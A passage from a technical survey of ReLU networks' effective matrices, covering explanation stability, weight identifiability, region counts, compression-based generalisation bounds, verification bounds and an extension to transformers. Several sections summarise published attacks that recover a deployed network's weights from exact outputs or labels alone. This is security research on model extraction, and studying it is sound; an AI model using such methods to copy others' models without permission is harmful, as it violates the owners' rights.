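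Smoothing makes explanations more stable. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with softplus, a curve that rounds off the bend at zero, and prove a limit on how fast the explanation can change. This limit is proportional to the sharpness of the curve, so more rounding gives more stability. SmoothGrad, which Wang and colleagues describe, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Both methods lose exactness, because softplus changes the function and an averaged gradient times the input generally does not add up to the output.

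A different approach is to change the network itself. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks harder to fool with small image changes have gradients that resemble the image more closely. This approach may produce clearer explanations for a new network, but it does not help explain one already in use.

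## What effective matrices reveal about the weights

The jumps in the effective matrix that make explanations unstable also carry information about the weights. Someone who can choose a network's inputs and see its exact outputs can measure the slope on both sides of a boundary between regions. The two slopes differ because one unit switches on or off at the boundary, so the difference reveals the direction of that unit's weights. Mathematicians use this to study when a network's function determines its weights, and cryptographers use it to test whether outsiders who can only query a model can recover its weights.

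### Direction without scale or sign

A gate flip changes the effective matrix by a column times a row, and the row contains the unit's weights. In the worked example with two outputs, with the hidden activation treated as the input, the matrices at (2, 1) and (2, 3) differ by a matrix with rows (2, -2) and (1, -1). This change alone shows that the unit's two weights are equal in size and opposite in sign. The position of the wall also determines the unit's bias relative to its weights, because the pre-activation is zero there.

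The change does not determine the separate scales of the row and the column. Incoming weights of (1, -1) with output weights of 2 and 1 produce the same change as (10, -10) with 0.2 and 0.1. This ambiguity is harmless because rescaling a unit in this way leaves the function unchanged.

The unknown sign affects the network's output. Suppose the incoming weights are (-1, 1) and the output weights are still 2 and 1. The wall and the jump across it are unchanged, but the gate is now on where it was off. Since ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z) = z, the two versions of the unit differ by a linear function, which has no bend and so does not affect the jump. With a single output, the original network gives -1 at (2, 1) and -5 at (2, 3), while the network with the reversed unit gives -3 at both.

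Occasionally, several reversals cancel. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use an identity that can be rearranged as

ReLU(2x - 1) - ReLU(2x) = ReLU(1 - 2x) - ReLU(-2x) - 1

Both units have reversed signs on the right, and a change in the output bias compensates. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that reversing units in the last hidden layer can leave the network's output unchanged only if the product of weight and gate matrices through those units alone is zero in the relevant regions. Here that product is 1·2 - 1·2 = 0. Such exact cancellations occur only for exceptional weights.

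For a unit in a deeper layer, the observed row also includes the weights and gates of all earlier layers, so recovering the unit's own weights requires knowing those layers. Even then, if a unit in the previous layer is off at the flip, its gate multiplies the connecting weight by zero, and that weight can be recovered only from another flip of the deeper unit, at an input where the earlier unit is on.

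### When the function determines the weights

A network's weights and biases are identifiable if every other setting that gives the same function in the same architecture can be obtained by reordering the units within layers and rescaling them by positive factors. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable settings, so small changes to any of these settings leave it identifiable. Earlier theorems required layers that never widen, or hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

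The proof uses the shapes of the walls. A first-layer unit's wall is straight, but a later unit's wall bends where it crosses an earlier unit's wall, because the earlier unit's gate changes the row that determines the later wall's direction. So if one of two walls bends where they cross, it belongs to the later unit.

The number of independent ways the function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, since each hidden unit has one scale that doesn't affect the function. The worked example with biases and one output has 13 parameters and three hidden units, so the number for its architecture is 10.

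The theorem says that nearly all architectures have some identifiable settings, not that most settings are identifiable. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, work out how common they are in networks with two hidden layers of at least two units, provided that the first is no wider than the input. Apart from exceptional coincidences, identifiability fails in exactly three cases:

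- A second-layer unit has only negative weights and a negative bias. First-layer activations are never negative, so this unit is always off.
- A second-layer unit has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always on and acts as a linear unit.
- One first-layer unit has only positive weights to the second layer, while every other weight and bias in the second layer is negative.

The third case is the least obvious. An example is

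ReLU(ReLU(x₁) - ReLU(x₂) - 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ - 1) - ReLU(x₂))

On the left, the first unit's gate flips at x₁ = 0, and on the right at x₁ = 1. The flip at 0 doesn't affect the output because the second-layer unit is off until x₁ exceeds 1. No number of queries could distinguish these two networks, although neither has a unit that could be removed without changing its output. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of parameter settings that are not identifiable even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function.

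Gegenfurtner and colleagues bound the share of weight settings that are identifiable, counting all settings within a ball around zero equally. The share is between 38% and 77% with two units in each hidden layer, between 75% and 88% with four, and above 99.9% with 16. Training does not choose weights evenly from a ball, so these figures don't measure how often trained networks are identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also prove that the first two layers of a network can be identifiable together, and the second and third together, when all three together are not, so checking layers in pairs is not enough.

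The results above assume that the architecture is known. Zhang and Bölcskei also compare networks with different architectures, such as ReLU(1 - ReLU(1 - x)), which has two hidden layers, and ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1), which has one. Both return 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. The paper gives rules for turning one such network into another, taken from a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Apart from degenerate cases, two networks with outputs between 0 and 1 compute the same function on inputs in that range exactly when finitely many applications of these rules turn one into the other. The function can still provide information about the network's depth. Grillo and Montúfar show that most architectures have an open set of parameter settings whose functions no shallower network of any width can compute, unless the shallower network's weights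 are exceptional.

### Recovery from exact outputs

The theorems assume complete knowledge of the function, whereas an attacker has a limited number of queries and finite precision. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters in less than an hour. In deeper networks, their method usually had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is 2^256 combinations for a layer of 256 units.

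Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found the signs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a power of the network's size. Their main method uses a statistical difference between the two sides of a unit's wall, which arises because the unit passes changes on only where its gate is on. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters, they found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes using a 256-core computer.

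The experiment assumed that each unit's weights were already known up to scale and sign, so it did not recover the whole network. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that the existing method for finding those weights failed in practice beyond the third hidden layer. They also repeated the sign test on the same architecture with a limited budget, and the main 2023 method alone got 15 signs wrong. Combining it with another method from the same paper gave the correct sign for every unit.

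Liu and colleagues then recovered complete but much smaller networks from their outputs. The two networks they recovered successfully, one trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10, each had eight hidden layers of eight units. The recovered networks' outputs were within 0.04% of the originals' on about three quarters of the input space. Each input value in that space could range from -1,000 to 1,000, so this result does not measure accuracy on ordinary images. Recovering the MNIST network took about 300 million queries, and the CIFAR-10 network took about 900 million. With 16 units per layer, the recovery stopped at the seventh hidden layer, where they found only 12 of the 16 units, and those with low precision.

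Rounding error is the main obstacle to recovering deeper layers, because each layer's estimates depend on those for earlier layers. The experiments used 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, while common 16-bit formats keep about three or fewer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their approach to work on convolutional networks without modification, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that attacks of this kind do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional models studied there.

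### Recovery from labels alone

Many services show users only the predicted class. These labels still contain information about the gates, because the boundary between two classes is flat within each linear region and bends where it crosses a wall. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that a network can be recovered from these bends in polynomial time.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) challenges the assumption that a reasonable number of queries will find a flip of every unit. In trained networks, the researchers found units that almost never changed state, including some in deeper layers that took exponentially many queries to flip. A unit that is always off can be ignored because it does not affect the output, but leaving out a unit that is always on causes errors that stop the recovery of later layers. No number of queries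 can reveal that unit's own weights if it never flips.

This objection applies to exact recovery in polynomial time and doesn't rule out copying the network's behaviour. Ito and colleagues show that flips in the next layer reveal the combined effect of the units that are always on. The resulting network matches the original as long as those units stay on and the inactive ones stay off.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the same researchers recovered trained networks from labels alone. The networks were 16 units wide, had four or six hidden layers and classified MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images. They recovered every unit except those that were always or almost always off. On 100,000 random Gaussian inputs, each recovered network gave the same label as the original more than 98% of the time. These inputs look like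 noise, so agreement on images of digits or clothes could be higher or lower.

The new method also found signs in a larger network, getting 506 of 510 in layers two to five of an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 units each. As in the 2023 experiment, this result covers only the signs, not the whole network.

### What the queries leave undetermined

A weight affects the output only when the units at both of its ends are on. If this never happens for the permitted inputs, the weight could have any value. Liu and colleagues found 104 such weights in their MNIST network, more than the 64 weights that connect two of its hidden layers. A wrong value for one of these weights can affect the output only when an input from outside the permitted range turns both units on.

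Other weights do affect the output but go undetected. This happens when two connected units are sometimes on together, but the earlier one is off every time the later one flips, so the flips contain no information about the weight between them. In a test that recovered each layer separately, with the earlier layers given, the MNIST network had eight such weights. Doubling the number of flips examined revealed none of them, although it reduced the number of weights missed for lack of queries from 11 to 5.

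A few missing weights can affect many inputs. The table shows the full recovery of the MNIST network. The second column counts only weights that can affect the output, and the third gives the share of the input space where no missing weight affects the output.

| Hidden layer | Weights recovered | Inputs unaffected by missing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 85.4% | 93.8% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 93.8% |
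| 7 | 86.3% | 76.2% |
| 8 | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| Whole network | 99.7% | 74.8% |

The total of 99.7% looks better than the results for individual layers because the first layer, with its 784 inputs, contains about 93% of all the weights. Layers 5 and 7 are missing similar shares of their weights, but the missing weights in layer 7 affect far more inputs. Liu and colleagues trace this mainly to one undetected weight that is in use for 11% of inputs.

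For an input that uses only correctly recovered weights, the original and recovered networks have the same effective matrix from the input, apart from numerical error. At a hidden layer, the columns of A_l may differ in order and scale between the two networks, because queries do not determine either.

Labels determine even less. As Ito and colleagues point out, adding the same linear function to every logit, or multiplying all logits by the same positive number, never changes the predicted class. An effective matrix recovered from labels can therefore differ from the original network's by an arbitrary row added to every row and an arbitrary positive scale. The added row cancels when one row is subtracted from another.

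## How far the fixed matrix holds when the hidden activation changes

The effective matrix A_l(x) stays exact only while the later gates do not change, but researchers often want to use it after changing the hidden activation, for example by adding noise or setting a unit to zero. If the change is v, the network's new output is

A_l (h_l + v) + c_l + e

where e is the error from gates that flip. It is zero up to the first flip, as in the worked example, and nothing in the matrix itself limits how large it becomes after that. Its size depends on how near the closest gates are to flipping, and on whether the errors from separate flips add up or cancel.

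### The distance to the nearest flip

As long as no gate flips, the pre-activation z of a later unit is a linear function of h_l. The distance from h_l to the boundary where that unit's gate flips is |z| divided by the length of the gradient of z with respect to h_l. The smallest such distance over all later units is the distance to the nearest flip. For the activation (2, 1) in the worked example, the three distances are 0.71, 1.34 and 2.12, so the nearest flip is 0.71 away.

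Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) uses the same formula with distances in the input space. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95–98% and measured the distance at 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the images. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of hidden units. Training and test images gave similar results. For a network with 200 hidden units, this range is 0.002 to 0.0075. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by 0.01 moves the input farther than this average distance.

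The matrix is exact only in a tiny neighbourhood of a typical input. It may still be a good approximation much further from that input, because a unit that has only just switched on or off adds almost no error.

### Fewer regions than the theory allows

A network with N hidden units could have up to 2^N activation patterns, and some networks come close to such exponential numbers. One construction uses 3n + 4 units to compute a zigzag with 2^n teeth. But Hanin and Rolnick found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases destroys most of the teeth. For networks with random weights, they proved that the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to N.

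They explain this one unit at a time. To create many regions along a line, a unit's pre-activation would have to cross zero many times. With moderate gradients, it cannot swing widely over a short distance. Many small swings could cross zero only if the bias kept the pre-activation close to zero, which is unlikely for a random bias. Each unit therefore flips only a few times along the line, whichever layer it is in.

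In the MNIST networks, the number of regions along the whole infinite line through the origin and a training image was close to N at the start of training and stayed within a small factor of N during it. The biases started with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so most of the initial flips must lie near the origin rather than between typical images.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended the result to higher dimensions by proving that a network with N neurons has, on average, at most (TN)^n/n! regions per unit of volume. Here n is the input dimension, N is at least n, and T depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. For a plane, their rule of thumb is N²/2 regions, so a network with three hidden layers of 32 units should have about 4,608. This is close to the 4,657 pieces into which 96 straight lines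 in general position cut a plane, so depth makes little difference to the average count.

They then tried to increase the number by training such networks to memorise random labels for points in a plane. The number rose somewhat as the networks memorised more, but never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value.

These results are consistent with the finding by He and colleagues that nearly every training image has its own activation pattern. When the input has more dimensions than the network has units, as with 784 pixels and 96 units, the bound is 2^N, which allows every possible activation pattern. The small counts apply to lines and planes, but they are still useful here because moving a hidden activation in one fixed direction also follows a line. The same reasoning suggests that each later unit will flip only a few times along that line.

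### Walls move away from the data late in training

Hanin and Rolnick followed training for 20 epochs, during which the distance to the nearest wall first grew and then shrank. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained networks for much longer and measured local complexity, the number of walls that cut through a small neighbourhood of a data point. They placed pairs of points on opposite sides of the data point and counted the units whose pre-activation did not have the same sign at all of these points. This count fell and then rose, and it fell again long after test accuracy had levelled off. In this additional phase, walls were much denser near the boundary between classes than away from it, and the networks became harder to fool with small adversarial changes.

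Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, give a version of local complexity that is easier to analyse. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias and define the complexity as the expected density of walls near the data. It is approximately

the sum, over hidden units, of the average of ‖∇z‖ × p_σ(z) × s

Here ∇z is the gradient of the unit's pre-activation with respect to the input, p_σ is the density of the noise, and s is 1 if a path of active units connects the unit to the output and 0 otherwise. A unit contributes most when its pre-activation is close to zero and changes quickly with the input. Patel and Montúfar prove that this quantity, up to constants, limits the function's average slope over the data. That suggests a link to robustness, although an average slope gives little information about the worst direction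 for a particular image.

The most recent measurements are in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Massive activations are a few hidden values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In the worked example, raising the first hidden value from 2 to 20 increases the distance to the nearest wall from 0.71 to 13.4. The paper proves a general version of this result. Suppose value k is so large that the vector of all the other values has length less than t|h_k|, and every unit's weight on value k is larger than t times the length of its other weights. Then a large enough h_k moves the activation arbitrarily far from every wall.

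This condition is hard to meet. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a typical weight is about 3% of the length of its row, so the massive value would have to be more than 30 times as large as all the others combined. Some units will also have almost no weight on the massive value. The proof therefore explains a tendency, and experiments are needed to measure how strong it is.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the effect by zeroing the largest activations in a vision transformer and two language models. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of randomly chosen activations. In the table, the fourth column is the share of predictions that an adversarial attack failed to change, and the last column is the local complexity, which can't be compared between models.

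| Model | Values set to zero | Accuracy | Unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| Small GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
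| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest values brought walls closer in all three models, which supports the claim that these values keep walls away. The evidence that distant walls cause robustness is weaker, because removing the largest values also damaged ordinary accuracy. Removing random values is not a close control, since it changes the activation much less. The proofs leave out attention and normalisation, which transformers use throughout.

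The experiment gives a more direct reason for caution with the effective matrix. Setting a unit with a massive activation to zero moves the hidden activation a very long way, into a region where a fixed matrix is valid over a shorter distance.

### Interlayer cushion

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) measured how much error the flips cause, which counting walls does not show. They wanted to explain why networks with more parameters than training examples still do well on new data. They proposed that if noise inside a network hardly affects its output, a much simpler network can do the same job.

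Let z_i be the vector of pre-activations in layer i, and let M_{i,j} be the function that computes z_j from z_i. Its Jacobian at z_i is

J_{i,j} = W_j D_{j-1} W_{j-1} ... W_{i+1} D_i

If j is the output layer, J_{i,j} is A_i D_i, the effective matrix with the gates of layer i included. Arora and colleagues leave biases out of their formulas, so z_j = J_{i,j} z_i.

The interlayer cushion μ_{i,j} compares what the matrix does to the signal with what it could do to a vector of the same length. It is the largest number for which

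μ_{i,j} ‖J_{i,j}‖_F ‖z_i‖ ≤ ‖J_{i,j} z_i‖

for every training example, where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. In the two-output version of the worked example, the effective matrix has rows (1, -3) and (2, 0) and Frobenius norm √14. The activation (2, 1) has length √5 and the output (-1, 4) has length √17, so the cushion for this one input is √17/(√14 × √5), or about 0.49.

A large cushion makes random noise fade. Suppose the noise has length ε‖z_i‖ and is spread evenly over the h units of layer i. With fixed gates, its average squared length after the matrix is ‖J_{i,j}‖_F² ε² ‖z_i‖²/h. Dividing by the squared length of the signal and taking the square root gives a relative error of at most

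ε / (μ_{i,j} √h)

Noise therefore fades relative to the signal when the cushion is larger than 1/√h. This happens when the signal lies along directions that the matrix stretches strongly, while the noise is spread over all directions. The cushion cannot exceed 1/√r, where r is the matrix's stable rank (its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm). With 1,000 units and a stable rank of 10, noise can fade by at most a factor of 10. In the worked example, the cushion is below 1/√2, so random noise of 10% grows to about 14%.

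### Interlayer smoothness

The cushion describes only the fixed matrix. Arora and colleagues describe the error from gate flips with a second quantity, interlayer smoothness. It is the largest number ρ for which

‖M_{i,j}(z_i + η) - J_{i,j}(z_i + η)‖ ≤ (1/ρ) × (‖η‖/‖z_i‖) × ‖z_j‖

for all pairs of layers and all training examples, with probability at least 1 - δ over the random noise η. (The printed definition has "smallest", but the inequality calls for the largest.) The left side is the difference between the real network and the frozen matrix. If no gate flips, it is zero. If the noise is 10% of the signal and ρ is 10, the frozen matrix is wrong by at most 1% of the output.

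A 1% error in the predicted output can be as large as the effect being studied. If 10% noise in the hidden activation fades by a factor of ten, it changes the output by only about 1%, so the frozen matrix could predict the output to within 1% and still miss the effect of the noise entirely. Smoothness limits the error relative to the output, but someone experimenting on a hidden layer needs to know the error relative to the change in the output.

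### From stable layers to a generalisation bound

Arora and colleagues use these quantities to compress a network one layer at a time. Before using any training data, their algorithm draws k random matrices with entries of 1 and -1. For each one, it stores one number, the sum of the products of its entries with the matching entries of the weight matrix. To approximate the weight matrix, it multiplies each random matrix by its stored number, adds the results, and divides by k. Only the k numbers count as parameters, since the random matrices do not depend on the data.

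The approximation error is spread out like Gaussian noise. If k is of order log(1/p)/κ², then for any fixed vectors u and v, the error in u^T W_i v is at most κ‖W_i‖_F ‖u‖ ‖v‖, except with probability p. With the later gates fixed, compressing layer i therefore changes z_j by at most

κ ‖J_{i,j}‖_F ‖W_i‖_F ‖h_{i-1}‖

The layer cushion μ_i is defined like the interlayer cushion, but for the single matrix W_i acting on h_{i-1}. It ensures that ‖W_i‖_F ‖h_{i-1}‖ is at most ‖z_i‖/μ_i. The interlayer cushion ensures that ‖J_{i,j}‖_F ‖z_i‖ is at most ‖z_j‖/μ_{i→}, where μ_{i→} is the smallest interlayer cushion from layer i upwards, capped at 1/√h. Together, these bounds limit the relative error to at most κ/(μ_i μ_{i→}), so layers with large cushions allow a large κ and need few parameters.

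The rest of the proof deals with flips. In a network of d layers, each layer may add a relative error of ε/d. The proof allows a third of this for the error with fixed gates and the other two thirds for flips, which is enough if ρ is at least 3d. The total number of parameters is then of order

(c² d²/ε²) × the sum, over layers, of 1/(μ_i² μ_{i→}²)

apart from a logarithmic factor. The constant c limits how much a layer's ReLUs shorten its vector of pre-activations. It enters because the algorithm has already changed the layers below.

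Few parameters imply good generalisation by a counting argument. If a network has q parameters with r possible values each, there are only r^q such networks. With m training examples, the training error and the true error of every one of them probably differ by at most order √(q log r/m). Compression also leaves a training example correctly classified if the correct logit originally led by a wide enough margin γ. With F as the greatest length of the output vector on the training set, the result is

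test error of the compressed network ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + Õ(√(c² d² F² Σ 1/(μ_i² μ_{i→}²) / (γ² m)))

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. Earlier bounds multiplied the norms of all the weight matrices, which assumes that every layer amplifies an error as much as it can. The cushions replace this worst case with what happens on the training data.

### What VGG-19 showed

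Arora and colleagues trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly and reached 92.45% validation accuracy. They then injected Gaussian noise into one layer at a time, scaling the noise to 10% of the length of that layer's input. The relative error fell rapidly as the noise passed through higher layers. In every layer except the first, the smallest interlayer cushion was at least 1/√h, where h is the number of channels in convolutional layers. Random noise injected at those layers should therefore not grow on average, even with fixed gates.

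Compressing a convolutional layer's shared weights once would put the same error at every position in the image, so the errors would not behave like independent noise. Arora and colleagues therefore use a different compressed copy at each position and make the copies random enough for the proof to work. The next table gives the number of parameters each layer needs according to the bound, leaving out the factors for depth, margin, logarithms and constants.

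| Layer | Actual parameters | Needed according to the bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,920 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 0.96% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The later layers, which hold most of the parameters, compress to a few percent or less. Layers 4 and 6 do not compress at all, and they dominate the sum in the bound. The seven layers in the table need about 4.2 million parameters together, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The square root of the ratio of parameters to images is about 9, but an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about this network's accuracy even without the omitted factors. It still improves greatly on earlier bounds of this type, the best of which was around 10^15.

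The bound is more convincing as an indicator of which networks generalise. An AlexNet trained on the real labels had larger layer cushions and a smaller c than one trained on shuffled labels, although both fitted their training data perfectly. In VGG-19, the bound and the test error both kept improving after the training error was nearly zero.

The evidence on flips is less complete. For a network of 19 layers, the theorem requires ρ to be at least 57. Arora and colleagues plot the distribution of the measured smoothness and describe 1/ρ as a small constant, but they do not state that ρ is that large. The fading noise also leaves the effect of flips uncertain, because it shows how the real network responds, not how far that response differs from the frozen matrix's.

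The theorem also covers only the compressed network, because the compression is guaranteed to preserve outputs on the training examples but not on new ones. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to the original network. Its framework requires the compression to preserve the output with high probability at any point where quantities such as the cushions have suitable values, whether or not the point is in the training set. The outputs of the two networks then rarely differ by much on new data, so a guarantee for the compressed network carries over to the original.

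### Why a chosen direction is harder than noise

These guarantees all concern noise that is independent of the weights. They may not cover changes to a hidden activation made by a researcher, who usually picks the direction for a reason, or by an attacker, who picks the most damaging one.

With fixed gates, J stretches a random change in the hidden activation by about ‖J‖_F/√h and a change in the worst direction by its spectral norm. The second factor is √(h/r) times the first, where r is again the stable rank. For 1,000 hidden units and a stable rank of 10, a change in the worst direction has ten times the effect of a typical random change of the same size.

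Arora and colleagues analyse the error from flips in a similar way for a single layer. A gate can flip only if the change to its pre-activation has the opposite sign and is larger than the pre-activation itself. What remains after the flip is therefore never larger than the change, so the vector ν of these remainders satisfies ‖ν‖ ≤ ‖η‖. The next weight matrix W turns ν into an output error Wν. If ν behaves like random noise, the error has length about ‖W‖_F ‖ν‖/√h, and ρ is about μ√h/c, where μ is the layer cushion of W. If ν points in the worst direction, the error can be as large as the spectral norm of W times ‖ν‖, and the guaranteed ρ is only μ√r/c, where r is now the stable rank of W. The two values of ρ again differ by a factor of √(h/r).

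The chosen direction also flips particular units with a shorter step. A step of length s along a unit's weight row w changes its pre-activation by s‖w‖, while a random step changes it by about s‖w‖/√h, where h is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a random step must be about 32 times as long to have the same effect on that unit. The longer step will flip other units on the way, but the resulting errors generally point in different directions and partly cancel. A change optimised to alter the output can flip units whose errors add up.

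In Armenta's counterfactual images, for example, the pixel changes calculated from the fixed matrix flipped gates and never produced the intended class. The matrix could have done well in noise tests on the same networks and still failed here.

### Following the function from region to region

Running the later layers once gives the exact output for a single new hidden activation, so the old matrix isn't needed for that. A matrix is useful for explaining the change in output or for covering many activations at once. Both remain possible after a ReLU switches on or off, as long as one updates the matrix at every switch.

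Along the straight line from h_l to h_l + v, the network passes through a series of regions. If a share t_s of the line lies in the region with matrix A^(s), the exact change in the output is

(t_1 A^(1) + t_2 A^(2) + ...) v

In the worked example, the first half of the line from (2, 1) to (2, 3) lies in the region with matrix (1, -3), and the second half lies in the region with matrix (-1, -1). The average matrix, (0, -2), gives the correct change of -4, whereas the first matrix alone gives -6. Integrated gradients uses the same kind of average.

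*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) covers a whole set of inputs in this way. Its algorithm starts at one input, records the activation pattern and derives the linear inequality that keeps each gate in its state. Like OpenBox, it solves a linear program for each inequality to check whether the others imply it, and discards those that are implied. The remaining inequalities define the region's walls. It then crosses each wall, finds the activation pattern on the other side and repeats the process until it has visited every region in the set.

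Crossing a wall can flip more than one unit. Suppose a later unit has no bias and its only input comes from one earlier unit, with a positive weight. The later unit is on exactly when the earlier one is, so both flip at the same wall. Vincent and Schwager prove that only units whose walls coincide with the one being crossed can change state, and they give a rule for finding their new states.

The method is exact and can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region, which suits safety checks on small control systems, such as a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The largest example, a system that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, had about 100,000 regions. But Vincent and Schwager report that even a few hundred units can produce between 100,000 and a million regions in a given set of inputs. Listing every region around a hidden activation is unrealistic for a large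 network, although following a single line is feasible.

### Bounding the gates that might flip

The alternative to tracking every flip is to accept some uncertainty about the gates. Suppose we allow h_l to vary within a set and can show that a unit's pre-activation z stays between -p and q. If both ends are positive, the gate is always on, and if both are negative, it is always off. Otherwise the gate is undecided, with p and q both positive. The ReLU curve bends upwards, so it lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, and above any line through zero with a slope a between 0 and 1:

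a z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ q (z + p)/(p + q)

The upper line is least accurate at z = 0, where the ReLU returns 0 and the line gives pq/(p + q).

Replacing each undecided ReLU with one of these lines makes the later layers linear again. An upper bound on an output uses the upper line where the unit's effect on that output is positive and the lower line where it is negative. A lower bound uses the opposite choices. This gives two effective matrices with constants, which bound the network's output from below and above over the whole set. Their gate matrices contain slopes between 0 and 1 as well as zeros and ones. CROWN, a verification method from 2018, computes such bounds by working backwards from the output.

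In the worked example, let the first hidden value stay at 2 while the second, y, ranges from 1 to 3. The second gate is always off and the third always on. The first unit's pre-activation is 2 - y, which lies between -1 and 1, so its gate is undecided. Its upper line is (3 - y)/2, and we can take 0 as its lower line. With output weights of 2 and -1 for the first and third units, this gives

-2 - y ≤ output ≤ 1 - 2y

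| y | Lower bound | Network output | Upper bound | Frozen matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -3 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| 2 | -4 | -4 | -3 | -4 |
| 3 | -5 | -5 | -5 | -7 |

The bounds prove that the output stays between -5 and -1 over the whole range, while the frozen matrix gives -7 at one end.

The bounds become looser with more layers because the errors compound. Suppose every pre-activation z in a layer lies between -r and r. With a lower slope of 1/2, each ReLU equals z/2 plus an unknown amount between 0 and r/2. A unit in the next layer multiplies these unknown amounts by its weights, so they can vary its pre-activation over a range of width Sr/2, where S is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. This alone is S/4 times the previous width of 2r. For 100 inputs and standard random starting weights, S is about 11, so the range grows by a factor of about 2.8 per layer and more than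 150 over five layers. Wider ranges also leave more gates undecided.

This growth starts only once many gates are undecided, so the bounds stay close to the exact matrix when the change to the hidden activation is small enough to leave most gates fixed. For larger changes, one can split an undecided gate into two cases, on and off, and bound each separately. This removes the uncertainty about that gate, but splitting 20 undecided gates can require about a million cases.

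## Extending the method to language models

Most current language models are transformers, which multiply values by attention weights, divide them by normalisation factors and pass them through smooth activation functions, so they have no on/off gates to record. One can still record the multiplier each step applies for one input, hold it constant and fold the model into a matrix. This matrix reproduces the output for that input, but unlike a ReLU network's effective matrix, it does not show how the model responds to small changes in the input.

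### What replaces the gates

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer adds its results to the numbers at every position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, much like the networks discussed so far. The model uses the numbers at the last position to compute one logit for each possible next token.

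An attention head at one position computes a score for that position and each earlier one. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The head multiplies the activations at each of these positions by a fixed matrix to get a value vector, then outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. If the attention weights are held constant, this output is a linear function of the activations.

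RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. If the divisor is fixed, the step only multiplies the vector by a constant.

The activation function SiLU, also called Swish, computes z × sigmoid(z). The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it acts as a gate that can be partly open. Many models use a gated product such as SwiGLU, which computes SiLU(u) × v, where u and v are different linear functions of the MLP's input.

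### Quotient and slope

A ReLU's gate is both the quotient of the output and the pre-activation, and the slope of the output. For SiLU, the quotient is sigmoid(z), but the slope is

sigmoid(z) + z × sigmoid(z) × (1 - sigmoid(z))

The extra term appears because a change in z also opens or closes the gate a little.

| Pre-activation z | SiLU output | Quotient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.091 |
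| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.928 |
| -1 | -0.269 | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| -2 | -0.238 | 0.119 | -0.091 |

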